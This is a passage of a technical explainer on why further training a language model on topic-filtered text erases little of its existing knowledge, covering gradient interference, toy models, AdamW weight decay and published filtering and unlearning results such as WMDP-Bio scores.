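# Why training on text lacking a topic erases little of a language model's prior knowledge of it

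## What it means to continue training on filtered text, and what counts as erased

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word, or a piece of one) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all of the model's knowledge of the world enters those parameters during pretraining, when developers train it on hundreds of billions of tokens of web pages, papers and books. Some of that text covers subjects a developer would rather keep out of the model, such as laboratory methods for altering dangerous viruses. The most direct way to keep a subject out is to delete the documents about it and pretrain a new model on the rest. Because this is expensive, researchers sometimes train a finished model a while longer on text with the subject removed, hoping to erase what it learned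 about the subject, but this usually erases little or none of it.

### How training changes a model

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The influenza A genome has eight segments." Given the words up to "eight", the model assigns the next token, "segments", some probability p. The loss at that position is −ln p, which comes to 0.69 if the model gave the right token even odds and 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. Pretraining lowers the average of this number over all positions in the text. To do so, the training software computes the gradient, which has one entry per parameter: the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Each training step then moves the parameters the other way,

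θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the loss on the current batch of text, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. L covers the current batch and nothing else. If no document in the batch mentions influenza, no term in the loss checks whether the model can still complete that sentence.

Developers rarely use the plain rule. Most use Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. The optimiser divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter with a tiny but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the size of each update at roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. The W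 in AdamW stands for weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, regardless of the data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then trained them on another 50 billion from a richer mixture of text. The two stages took 119,209 and 11,921 steps, at about 4.2 million tokens per step.

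Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can resume training from it, on the same text or on different text. Continued pretraining means doing this with ordinary documents and the same next-token loss. Fine-tuning is the same operation on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Whoever resumes training has to choose a learning rate each time. O'Brien and colleagues let theirs fall to zero by the end of their runs, as is common, so anyone continuing from that point has to raise it again, and how far they raise it affects how much the parameters change.

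### Two procedures and their prices

A filter removes the documents on a topic, leaving the retained text. A from-scratch run starts from random parameters and trains only on the retained text, so its training data contains nothing on the topic except what the filter missed. Continued pretraining takes less compute because it starts from a checkpoint already pretrained on the unfiltered text, then trains it further on the retained text.

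Training from scratch on filtered text and continuing to pretrain a checkpoint on it can use the same text, loss and optimiser. They differ only in their starting point. Training from scratch begins with random parameters, which hold no knowledge of the topic, while continued pretraining begins with a checkpoint that holds everything the model has learned about it. Continued pretraining only leaves the topic out of the new text and has no step aimed at removing that knowledge. Unlearning methods do have such a step. Some train on the topic's own documents with the sign of the gradient reversed, to raise the loss on those documents.

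Continued training is tempting because it can take far less compute than pretraining a new model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia, for each 6.9-billion-parameter run. For models of the same size and about the same number of tokens, O'Brien and colleagues report 15,632 hours, or about five days on 128 H100s, and they did all their pretraining under a compute contract of $476,000. At the higher of those two hourly figures, a billion tokens of continued pretraining would take about 36 hours on one H100.

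Developers usually need more than one training run, because every change to the filter requires a new one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run, and may then have to start over. EleutherAI, the research lab that led the *Deep Ignorance* project, says in its plain-language summary post that the cost and effort of pretraining are one reason the effectiveness of filtering went unstudied for so long.

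Cost also limits how long continued pretraining can usefully run. At hundreds of billions of tokens, it costs as much as the from-scratch run it is meant to replace. Forgetting that begins only at that length is interesting, but it offers no savings over training from scratch.

### What a from-scratch run achieves

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove the material behind WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on virology, genetic engineering and related subjects, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and dropped every pretraining document that contained two or more of them, which was 8.4% of the total. For the final 50 billion tokens, they tried two filters. The strong filter applied the blocklist again. The weak filter ran a small text classifier on the documents the blocklist flagged and removed only those the classifier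 also flagged, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. They also trained a baseline model with the same architecture and settings on the unfiltered data.

WMDP-Bio offers four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the questions that three other language models had all answered correctly when shown only the options. They also ran a cloze version, in which the evaluation software computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one as its answer, so the options never appear together in the prompt. They checked general ability with several tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

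| Training text | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models score at chance on the cloze test, but on multiple choice they keep at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin probably comes from general biology that the filter rightly left in, and some from skill at spotting a plausible option. On the 405 guessable questions that O'Brien and colleagues had excluded, the filtered models scored 49% and 57%. A model can evidently score well above chance on a topic whose documents it has hardly seen. The fair target for a checkpoint trained further on filtered text is therefore the from-scratch model's score of 34 or 35%, and a score above 25% does not by itself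 prove that earlier knowledge remains.

Filtering did little to reduce general ability. The average score across MMLU and three tests of language and common sense was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing biology by fine-tuning the filtered models on the scientific papers from which the test questions came, using 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered baseline. For comparison, the team treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Before any further fine-tuning, this treated model scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on the multiple-choice test. A small amount of fine-tuning brought its score back up to the baseline, even when the text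 was ordinary Wikipedia articles rather than biology. The filtered models gained nothing from the Wikipedia articles, because they mostly lacked the knowledge that the treated model still had.

Other experiments that trained models from scratch on filtered text also reduced knowledge of the removed topic, by varying amounts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medicine from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, while their results on non-medical subjects were largely unchanged apart from a slight drop in biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, found a smaller effect after filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy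 on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of about a third of the margin over guessing.

Slow acquisition depends on the yardstick, too. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, scored their models on the loss over unseen medical papers instead of on exam answers. By that measure a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with its unfiltered twin after only 0.1 million tokens of medical fine-tuning. My best guess would be

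 that much of this loss lies in the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which a model picks up far sooner than it picks up facts.

### Four things "erased" can mean

In the weakest sense, a topic is erased when the model stops bringing it up. Researchers test this by letting the model write freely and counting how often the topic appears. A falling count shows behavioural suppression and little else. A model trained for a while on text without virology learns from that text that virology rarely comes next, but it may still answer questions about virology well.

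In a stronger sense, knowledge is erased when the model fails questions about it, which is what WMDP-Bio and similar exams measure. The circuit-breaking result shows the limit of this definition, since that model failed the exam and then recovered after training on Wikipedia.

A third possibility, called representational forgetting, is that the model lacks the internal features that supported the knowledge, such as the patterns of activity that distinguish one family of viruses from another. Researchers usually look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Probe results need to be compared with those from a model trained from scratch on filtered text, because even that model has some features related to the topic. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as the unfiltered one did,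 but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A coarse probe will therefore detect medicine in a model that was never trained on it, and only probes for finer distinctions are much use for measuring lost knowledge.

In the strictest sense, a topic is erased only if the model needs as much training to regain it as a model never trained on it needs to learn it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can fail this test even when its outputs suggest the topic is gone. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean for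 up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random parameters to match the same outputs, was about as slow as the oracle, which indicates that the bilingual model's advantage came from Korean left in its parameters.

Unlearning methods tend to fail this test as well. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, for every method they tried that largely preserved the model's other abilities.

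The thesis to test is that continued pretraining on filtered text leaves most prior knowledge of the removed topic in place, at least when the run is short enough to save money compared with training from scratch. The model may mention the topic less, but it should still answer most of the questions it could answer before. It should also relearn anything it lost much faster than a from-scratch model could learn it.

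Some findings appear to contradict this. Neural networks have had a reputation for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills under new training, since McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. When Luo and colleagues kept training small models on restricted data for long enough, the internal features decayed too. In their bilingual models, the removed language also became much harder to relearn.

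## What the gradient from filtered text does to a fact it never mentions

The gradient determines whether a training step on filtered text can weaken a model's knowledge of the removed topic, and much of the answer follows from the form of the loss.

### The loss has no term for an absent context

Let x stand for a context, meaning all the text before some position, and y for a token that might come next. The average loss over a corpus is

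L(θ) = − Σₓ π(x) Σ_y q(y|x) ln p(y|x),

where π(x) is the share of positions in the corpus with context x, q(y|x) is how often y follows that context there, and p(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. If the filter has removed every occurrence of a context, π(x) is zero. The term for that context drops out of the sum and contributes nothing to the gradient.

The last layer of the network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the standard result that the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is p − 1 if that token came next and p otherwise, where p is the probability the model gave it. A training step therefore raises the logit of the token that occurred and lowers each of the others in proportion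 to its probability. For a context x that remains in the filtered text, the average gradient on the logit of token y is π(x)[p(y|x) − q(y|x)], where π(x) is how often the context occurs and q(y|x) is how often y follows it. This gradient is zero once the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

Suppose a checkpoint that has read plenty of virology starts a document on virology 1% of the time when it writes from an empty page, and correctly answers "How many segments does the influenza A genome have?" 90% of the time. Treat the choice of subject as a single token. Every retained document starts from the same empty page and none goes on to virology, so the gradient on the virology logit is 0.01 − 0 = 0.01, and training lowers that logit. The gradient equals the probability, so it shrinks as the probability falls. If only this logit moves, under plain gradient descent, the probability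 falls roughly as 1/(100 + t), where t measures training in suitable units. Going from 1% to 0.5% takes 100 units, going from 0.5% to 0.25% takes another 200, and each later halving takes twice as long as the one before, so the probability never reaches zero.

The influenza question, by contrast, never appears in the retained text, so the loss has no term for it and nothing directly pushes the model's 90% probability for "eight" up or down. If the question had appeared with its answer, the gradient on the logit for "eight" would have been 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the training step would have raised that logit slightly. Filtering removes this small reinforcement but doesn't train the model to answer wrongly.

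Luo and colleagues derive the same split exactly for a simplified model in which training adjusts only the final layer and different contexts have orthogonal features. After one training step, the logits for a context x change by a constant times π(x)[q(·|x) − p(·|x)], which is zero if x is missing from the new text.

This argument is weak because the exact wording of an exam question was probably missing from the unfiltered text as well. Nearly every context longer than a sentence or two occurs at most once in a corpus. The model can still answer the question because training on other sentences about influenza changed parameters that it also uses to answer this one. Training on filtered text might change those parameters again and remove the fact.

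### Interference through shared parameters

Write g_R for the gradient of the loss on retained text and g_T for the gradient of the loss on the topic's own text. One plain gradient step on retained text moves the parameters by −η g_R. For a small step, the loss on the topic changes by its slope times that movement:

ΔL_T ≈ −η g_T · g_R.

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point broadly the same way, the dot product is positive and training on the retained text lowers the topic loss. If they point in opposite ways, the topic loss rises, and if they are orthogonal, it doesn't change. Papers on plant genetics could plausibly improve a model's knowledge of virology slightly, since both subjects use the vocabulary of genes and proteins. Papers on a plant virus with a three-part genome could damage that knowledge by raising the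 probability of "three" after "the genome has".

Ren looks at how one training step on one example changes the log-probabilities on another, and splits this effect into three factors. One is the error on the training example, p − 1 or p − 0 as above. Another measures how far the two examples depend on the same parameters. The third converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Ren shows this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. A single large step on an image of a 4 makes the network more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike, but barely changes its prediction for a 0.

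The conversion factor, 1 − p, partly protects facts the model knows well. Suppose a step narrows the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of its only rival by 0.1. The log-probability of the right answer then falls by about 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is its probability before the step. If p was 50%, it drops to 47.5%, but if p was 90%, it drops only to 89.1%.

These formulas drop terms in η², which Ren notes can matter over a long run. They matter particularly for a fact the model has learned as well as it can. The loss on that fact is near its minimum, so g_T is close to zero and the first-order effect nearly vanishes. The remaining second-order effect can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged.

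The dot products between gradients on whole corpora seem to be mostly positive or small. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared the gradient on generic text with the gradients on ten corpora, at one fixed state of one model. All ten alignments were positive, from 0.105 for Project Gutenberg books to 0.471 for a collection of formal mathematics and code, so a step on generic text tends to lower the loss on other text too. *TFGN* (2026) reports an average absolute cosine of 0.027 between gradients on ordinary prose and biomedical text, against 0.418 between two programming languages. The 0.027 comes from an architecture designed to stop training on one domain from disturbing another, so an ordinary transformer may show more overlap. Absolute values also don't show whether the overlap helps or harms.

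Neither measurement isolates a fact. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that gradients from two question sets align closely when the answers have the same format, such as a single letter, and hardly at all when the formats differ, almost regardless of subject. A positive alignment between two corpora may therefore reflect shared grammar and layout, and it doesn't show whether the model retains a particular fact, such as that the influenza genome has eight segments.

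### A model with two parameters

A linear model with two weights is small enough to track a fact through training. For an input (x₁, x₂), it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is half the squared error. The retained example is r = (1, 0), the topic example is t = (0.6, 0.8), and the correct output for both is 1. Training on both examples gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, which fits them exactly.

If training then continues on r alone, the gradient is the error on r times r, so it is always a multiple of (1, 0) and can never change w₂. Here the error is zero, so w₁ doesn't change either, and the topic prediction remains 1. A model trained from scratch on r alone starts at (0, 0), ends at (1, 0) and predicts 0.6 for the topic. The model that continued training gets the other 0.4 from w₂, so further training on r cannot remove it.

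In the same model, continued training on r can either improve or worsen the topic prediction. If the original training had stopped early, with w₁ at 0.9, the topic prediction would start at 0.94, and continued training on r would raise it to 1. If instead the original training had finished but the new text's target for r were 0.9, w₁ would fall to 0.9 and the topic prediction would drop from 1 to 0.94. This drop of 0.06 is the overlap between the two examples, 0.6, times the error on the retained one, 0.1, so this kind of forgetting occurs only when both are nonzero.

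The same holds with more parameters and more examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the retained inputs, so training moves the parameters only in directions those inputs span and leaves the component orthogonal to all of them unchanged. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that on a quadratic loss with many minima, gradient descent converges to the minimum nearest its starting point. A continued run therefore settles near the old checkpoint, while a from-scratch run settles near its random start, even though both minimise the same loss on the same text. In a small image classifier, they found that the gap between the two outcomes grew as they removed more of the training data.

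A transformer is not linear, because its internal features change as it trains. To test how much this matters, Luo and colleagues compared a small transformer with a linear approximation around its checkpoint, training both on sequences from an artificial grammar with some rules deleted. Both stopped producing the patterns of deleted lowest-level rules at about the same time, but the full network adapted sooner when higher-level rules were deleted. The linear approximation therefore describes the start of training fairly well and later training less well.

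### Overlap between kernels

In the linear model, overlap was the dot product of two inputs. The equivalent for a network is the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of the gradients of the model's outputs on the two inputs, taken with respect to all the parameters. A large value means that changing the model's output on one input tends to change its output on the other.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, use this kernel to derive how much a model forgets of one task while learning another. They assume that the kernel stays constant during training, which is accurate for extremely wide networks. Let forgetting be the summed squared change in the model's predictions on the removed topic. With T for the topic and R for the retained text, their result is

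forgetting = ‖ U_T Σ_T (V_Tᵀ V_R) M ỹ ‖².

V_T holds the parameter directions that matter to the topic, and V_R holds those that matter to the retained text. The singular values of their product, the overlap matrix, are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. Σ_T gives how strongly the topic's predictions respond along each direction, and U_T is a rotation that leaves the size unchanged. The residual ỹ is the model's remaining error on the retained text, and M converts it into a change in the parameters. The numbers from the two-parameter model give 1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 before squaring, which matches the earlier result.

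If the residual is zero, the model forgets nothing, however large the overlap. The size of the residual is a big difference between continued pretraining on filtered text and the classic demonstrations of catastrophic forgetting. In those demonstrations, a network learns one task and is then trained on an unfamiliar one, so the residual starts out large. A checkpoint that resumes training on a filtered copy of its own corpus has already learned that text about as well as its size and training allow, and the residual is whatever it had failed to learn. Resuming on a different corpus, or on text in a new format, makes the residual larger and weakens the protection against forgetting.

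Overlap is also not harmful in itself. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, separate two things that a single measure of overlap mixes together. In a simplified version of their theory, with fixed hidden layers, the error on an old task after learning a new one is

F = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

Here γ_RF measures how far the two tasks rely on the same features, and γ_rule measures how far they use those features in the same way. The network forgets little when both are high or both are low. It forgets most when the tasks use the same features but require different outputs. Shan and colleagues tested this on image sets, varying how many images two tasks shared and how many of the shared labels they flipped. Forgetting tracked the difference between γ_RF and γ_rule, and input overlap alone made no difference.

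Most filtered text falls on the harmless side of this distinction. Articles about volcanoes and football use English grammar the same way articles about influenza do. The plant virus with a three-part genome is one of the exceptions, because a sentence about it needs a different word from a similar sentence about influenza. A model can avoid even that conflict if it keeps track of which virus the sentence is about, so the first facts to degrade would probably be those it had only partly distinguished from similar facts.

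### The balance that filtering upsets

Pretraining on a mixture of texts involves compromises between them, and removing one text disturbs those compromises, so the retained text is not simply neutral toward a fact it never mentions.

Let the topic make up a share s of the training text. The pretraining loss is then s L_T + (1 − s) L_R. If pretraining has reached a minimum, the total gradient is zero:

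s g_T + (1 − s) g_R = 0, and so g_R = −[s/(1 − s)] g_T.

The topic and retained gradients have to cancel, but neither has to be zero. Once the filter removes the topic, nothing cancels the retained gradient, so a step that lowers the retained loss raises the topic loss. By the interference formula, the first step raises the topic loss by about η[s/(1 − s)]‖g_T‖², even though the filtered text never mentions the topic.

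That push is usually small. The pretraining filter used by O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.4% of documents. If this is also the topic's share of the loss, s, then s/(1 − s) is 0.092, and the first step on the filtered text is the same as gradient ascent (sign-reversed training) on the removed documents at about one eleventh of the learning rate. For a topic that makes up 1% of the text, the fraction is one ninety-ninth. Bae and colleagues start from the same reasoning for a single example in their study of influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how a model would change without one of its training examples. Removing one example out of N leaves a push of only 1/N times that example's gradient.

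If the model has enough capacity to fit both the topic and everything else, the original model can already minimize the loss on the retained text while still knowing the topic. The gradients on the topic text and the retained text, g_T and g_R, are then both zero, so training on the filtered text doesn't change the parameters. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves a general version of this. When a model fits every training example exactly, the loss gradients vanish on both the removed and the retained examples. Any unlearning method that builds its update from those gradients therefore leaves the parameters unchanged, apart from any random noise it adds.

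Block and colleagues conclude that low loss on the retained data is too weak a definition of success. They instead look for the simplest model that fits the retained data, for instance the one with the smallest parameters, by moving only in directions orthogonal to the retained gradients. In the two-parameter model, this shrinks w₂ to zero and leaves w₁ unchanged, which gives exactly the from-scratch solution. The gradient from retained text never shrinks w₂, though weight decay does so crudely.

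The theorem does not apply directly to language models, since no model can predict every next token with certainty. Many sentences have several reasonable continuations, and the best a model can do is match their frequencies. When it does, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual batches still fluctuate and move the parameters a little at each step.

In cases between a perfect fit to both kinds of text and a hard compromise between them, the gradient from the retained text tends to be weakest where the model has kept most of the topic. In a one-parameter example, the topic's text alone would set the parameter w to 1 and the retained text alone would set it to 0. The topic loss is ½(w − 1)² and the retained loss is ½aw², where a sets how steeply the retained loss rises as w moves away from 0. If 5% of the pretraining text is about the topic, pretraining settles at w =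 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95a). Continued training on the retained text alone then moves w towards 0.

| Steepness of the retained loss (a) | w after pretraining on both | Steps of plain gradient descent to halve w, at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 70 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | about 1,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | about 69,000 |
| 0 | 1.00 | never |

When the retained loss is steep, the model forgets quickly, but pretraining left it with hardly anything to forget. When the loss is shallow, the model starts with nearly all of the topic's preferred setting and loses it very slowly. A moderately long run could do noticeable damage for values in the middle of the table. Given enough steps, any value of a above zero takes w all the way down, so a small a slows forgetting but doesn't limit it.

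### What the balance argument assumes

The derivation requires a checkpoint at a minimum, but real checkpoints are not at one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes modern networks as typically trained to parameters "neither optimal nor stationary". Bae and colleagues used a two-layer transformer trained on a standard collection of news text to compare the effect that influence functions predicted for removing an example with the effect of actually retraining without it. The largest source of disagreement was that the original model had not converged, so much of the change in the retrained model came from the extra training rather than the missing example.

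For a large checkpoint, the gradient from the retained text probably reflects mostly unfinished general learning, with a small part due to the loss of the removed topic's opposing gradient. The positive alignments in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* are consistent with this, because at an exact minimum the gradient on one part of the mixture would point directly against the gradient on the rest. Since general learning often helps with other text, a model might even improve slightly on the removed topic at first.

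The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, which would cancel the small factor s/(1 − s) if batches had no noise, making the push against the topic as strong as full gradient ascent. But real batches are noisy, and when the steady push on a parameter is much smaller than the fluctuations from batch to batch, Adam divides by the size of the fluctuations and the push stays small. The step counts in the table could still be far too high for a parameter with little noise.

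Finally, the derivation leaves out weight decay, which shrinks parameters toward zero. With weight decay, the gradients at the end of pretraining balance this shrinkage as well as each other, so removing the topic's text also removes the gradient that kept the topic's own parameters from shrinking.

### Where "no gradient against existing knowledge" holds

Filtered text provides exactly zero gradient against old knowledge only in two idealised cases, when the topic depends on parameter directions that the retained text does not use at all or when the model already fits the retained text perfectly. People sometimes cite the absence of such a gradient to explain why old knowledge persists. Luo and colleagues adopt this explanation as a hypothesis for their grammar models, proposing that the average gradient neither damages nor preserves the features behind the deleted rules.

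This approximation is reasonable for ordinary filtering, where the topic makes up a few per cent of the corpus, and the checkpoint has already been trained on a lot of similar text and already assigns high probability to the facts in question. Each of these conditions makes the harmful term smaller but not zero, and the argument doesn't bound its total over a very long training run.

Training on filtered text does make a model less likely to bring up the removed topic unprompted. Every retained document has an opening, and training on that opening lowers the probability that the model will begin a document on the removed topic.

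The claim also fails when the removed part is large. If a model learns from two languages in equal amounts and training then continues in only one, s is one half. At a minimum of the loss on the combined text, the two languages' gradients would be equal in size and opposite in direction. In a small model with little spare capacity, the remaining language's gradient could push the weights substantially. The bilingual experiments by Luo and colleagues removed a language that made up about half the text, so their results may overstate the effect of filtering out a narrow subject.

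### Adding an explicit push

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi compare filtering with training that works directly against a topic. They describe filtering as giving "no explicit signal" about how the model should behave on the removed domain. They removed the most medical documents from a corpus of educational web pages, up to 20% of its tokens, and pretrained models on the rest. In the *DETER* runs, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents after every 50 pretraining steps. The learning rate for these added steps was three to five times the normal one.

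They measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions, averaged over four sets of questions. A higher loss means that the model assigns the right answer a lower probability. After pretraining, they also applied RMU to the filtered model. RMU is an unlearning method that steers the model's internal activity on medical text towards a random pattern. The table below gives losses for models of 1.03 billion parameters, relative to a model trained on everything. The last column shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to reach the same loss on such papers as the model trained on everything.

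| Training | Medical questions | Biology questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with gradient ascent (*DETER*) | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

With ascent, the medical loss rose more than three times as much as with filtering alone, and the loss on general text hardly changed. RMU raised the medical loss even further but left the model able to relearn nearly as quickly as before, so the size of the increase from explicitly training against a topic is a poor guide to how long the effect will last.

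All of these models started from random parameters, so the 1.27 measures medicine that the filtered model never learned, not how much filtered text can make a trained model forget. A checkpoint that already knew medicine would start at zero on this scale, and by the arguments above, training it on filtered text alone should raise that value only slowly. The experiment also doesn't show that ascent steps would work as well on such a checkpoint, where they would have to remove existing knowledge rather than prevent the model from acquiring it.

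The biology column shows interference in the other direction, with medical gradients damaging a neighbouring subject that the developers wanted to keep. Ascent on medical documents raised the biology loss beyond the effect of filtering by 0.52 in the smallest model (113 million parameters), 0.43 at 224 million, 0.30 at 521 million and 0.15 in the largest. Larger models may have more capacity to represent the two subjects separately, but the largest run also used gentler ascent steps, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each setting.

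## How weight decay and optimiser noise wear knowledge away

The gradient from retained text does little to a well-learned fact about the removed topic, but two other processes change the parameters at every training step. Weight decay shrinks them towards zero, and random differences between batches move them back and forth. Both happen even when the topic never appears in the text, so both could in principle erase knowledge that training no longer reinforces. How much they erase depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

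### The AdamW update

With g_t for the gradient at step t, AdamW's two running averages are:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so the optimiser divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ. With m̂_t and v̂_t for the corrected averages, the parameter becomes

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} − η_t m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε).

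Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, λ is the decay coefficient, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as "a kind of default" for pretraining language models. If a parameter's gradient is always zero, the second term is zero and each step multiplies the parameter by 1 − η_t λ.

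### How much of an old update survives

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, apply this rule repeatedly from the first step to the last. Writing u_t for the fraction m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε), they get

θ_T = w(0, T) θ₀ − Σ_t w(t, T) η_t u_t,

where w(t₁, t₂) is the product of (1 − η_i λ) over all steps i after t₁, up to and including t₂.

With weight decay, the final parameters are a weighted sum of the random starting values and every update since. The weight w, which Bordt and colleagues call the cumulative weight decay, is the share of an update made at step t₁ that remains at step t₂. It is the product of (1 − η_i λ) over the steps in between, where η_i is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Since η_i λ is tiny, the product is very close to exp(−λ Σ η_i), so the share depends only on λ and the sum of the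 learning rates.

At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks every earlier update by 0.003%. Half of an update is gone after about 23,000 steps (ln 2 / 0.00003), and 99% after about 154,000. Continued pretraining often uses a lower learning rate. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the half-life is about 231,000 steps, and a run of 2,000 steps leaves 99.4% of each update made before it began (λ Σ η_i = 0.006).

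Suppose the model answers the influenza question correctly with probability 90% and has one rival answer, so the gap between the two logits is ln 9, or about 2.2. If decay shrinks the gap in proportion to the weights, the 2,000 steps lower the probability from 90% to 89.9%, and a full half-life lowers it to 75%. The loss would be greater if the fact passed through two weight matrices in a row with nothing restoring the scale between them. Halving both would leave a quarter of the gap and a probability of 63%.

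Weight decay acts at each step, so batch size matters when comparing runs by their number of tokens. A billion tokens takes about 240 steps at the 4.2 million tokens per step that O'Brien and colleagues used, but about 61,000 steps at 16,384 tokens per step, which is more typical of a small research project. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the first run would leave 99.9% of the old updates and the second 83%.

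### The embedding of an absent word

The formula is easiest to check on a parameter that never receives a gradient. A language model's input table holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Its output table holds the vectors it multiplies by its final internal state to produce the logits. Some models use the same table for both, and their embeddings are called tied. In an untied model, a token's input embedding gets a gradient only from batches that contain the token. Land and Bartolo (2024) pointed out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that if the token never appears, only weight decay can move its embedding.

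*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small models whose vocabulary included 500 tokens that never occurred in the training text. The formula predicts that an untied input embedding for such a token keeps about 41% of its original length after 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, and all 500 embeddings matched this to five significant digits. When Liu and colleagues tied the input and output embeddings or switched off weight decay for the embeddings, the vectors stayed at their normal size.

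They found the same effect in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens. It had 251 input embeddings close to zero, and none of their tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training data. All but one of these embeddings had lengths between 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², roughly what the formula gives for the published learning-rate schedule. Tokens that occurred in the sample had embeddings with lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. This near-complete erasure took about 1.2 million steps at learning rates of up to 4 × 10⁻⁴. In the 2,000-step continuation above, such an embedding would lose 0.6% of its length.

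Training recipes differ in whether they apply weight decay to embeddings. Among 291 sets of published weights, Liu and colleagues found near-zero input embeddings for usable tokens in 67 of the 190 untied models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and in none of the 101 tied ones. Those 67 were presumably trained with decay on their embeddings. The OLMo team exempted embeddings from decay in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) after finding that very small ones led to large gradients in the early layers and less stable training. Under that recipe, the input embedding of a word absent from the training text would not change.

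A topic filter rarely creates this situation. Tokenisers split most technical terms into shorter pieces, and the pieces of a virus's name also appear in retained text on other topics. The embedding result confirms the arithmetic of weight decay, but most of what a model knows about virology is stored in weights that the model also uses to process retained text.

### What the formula leaves out

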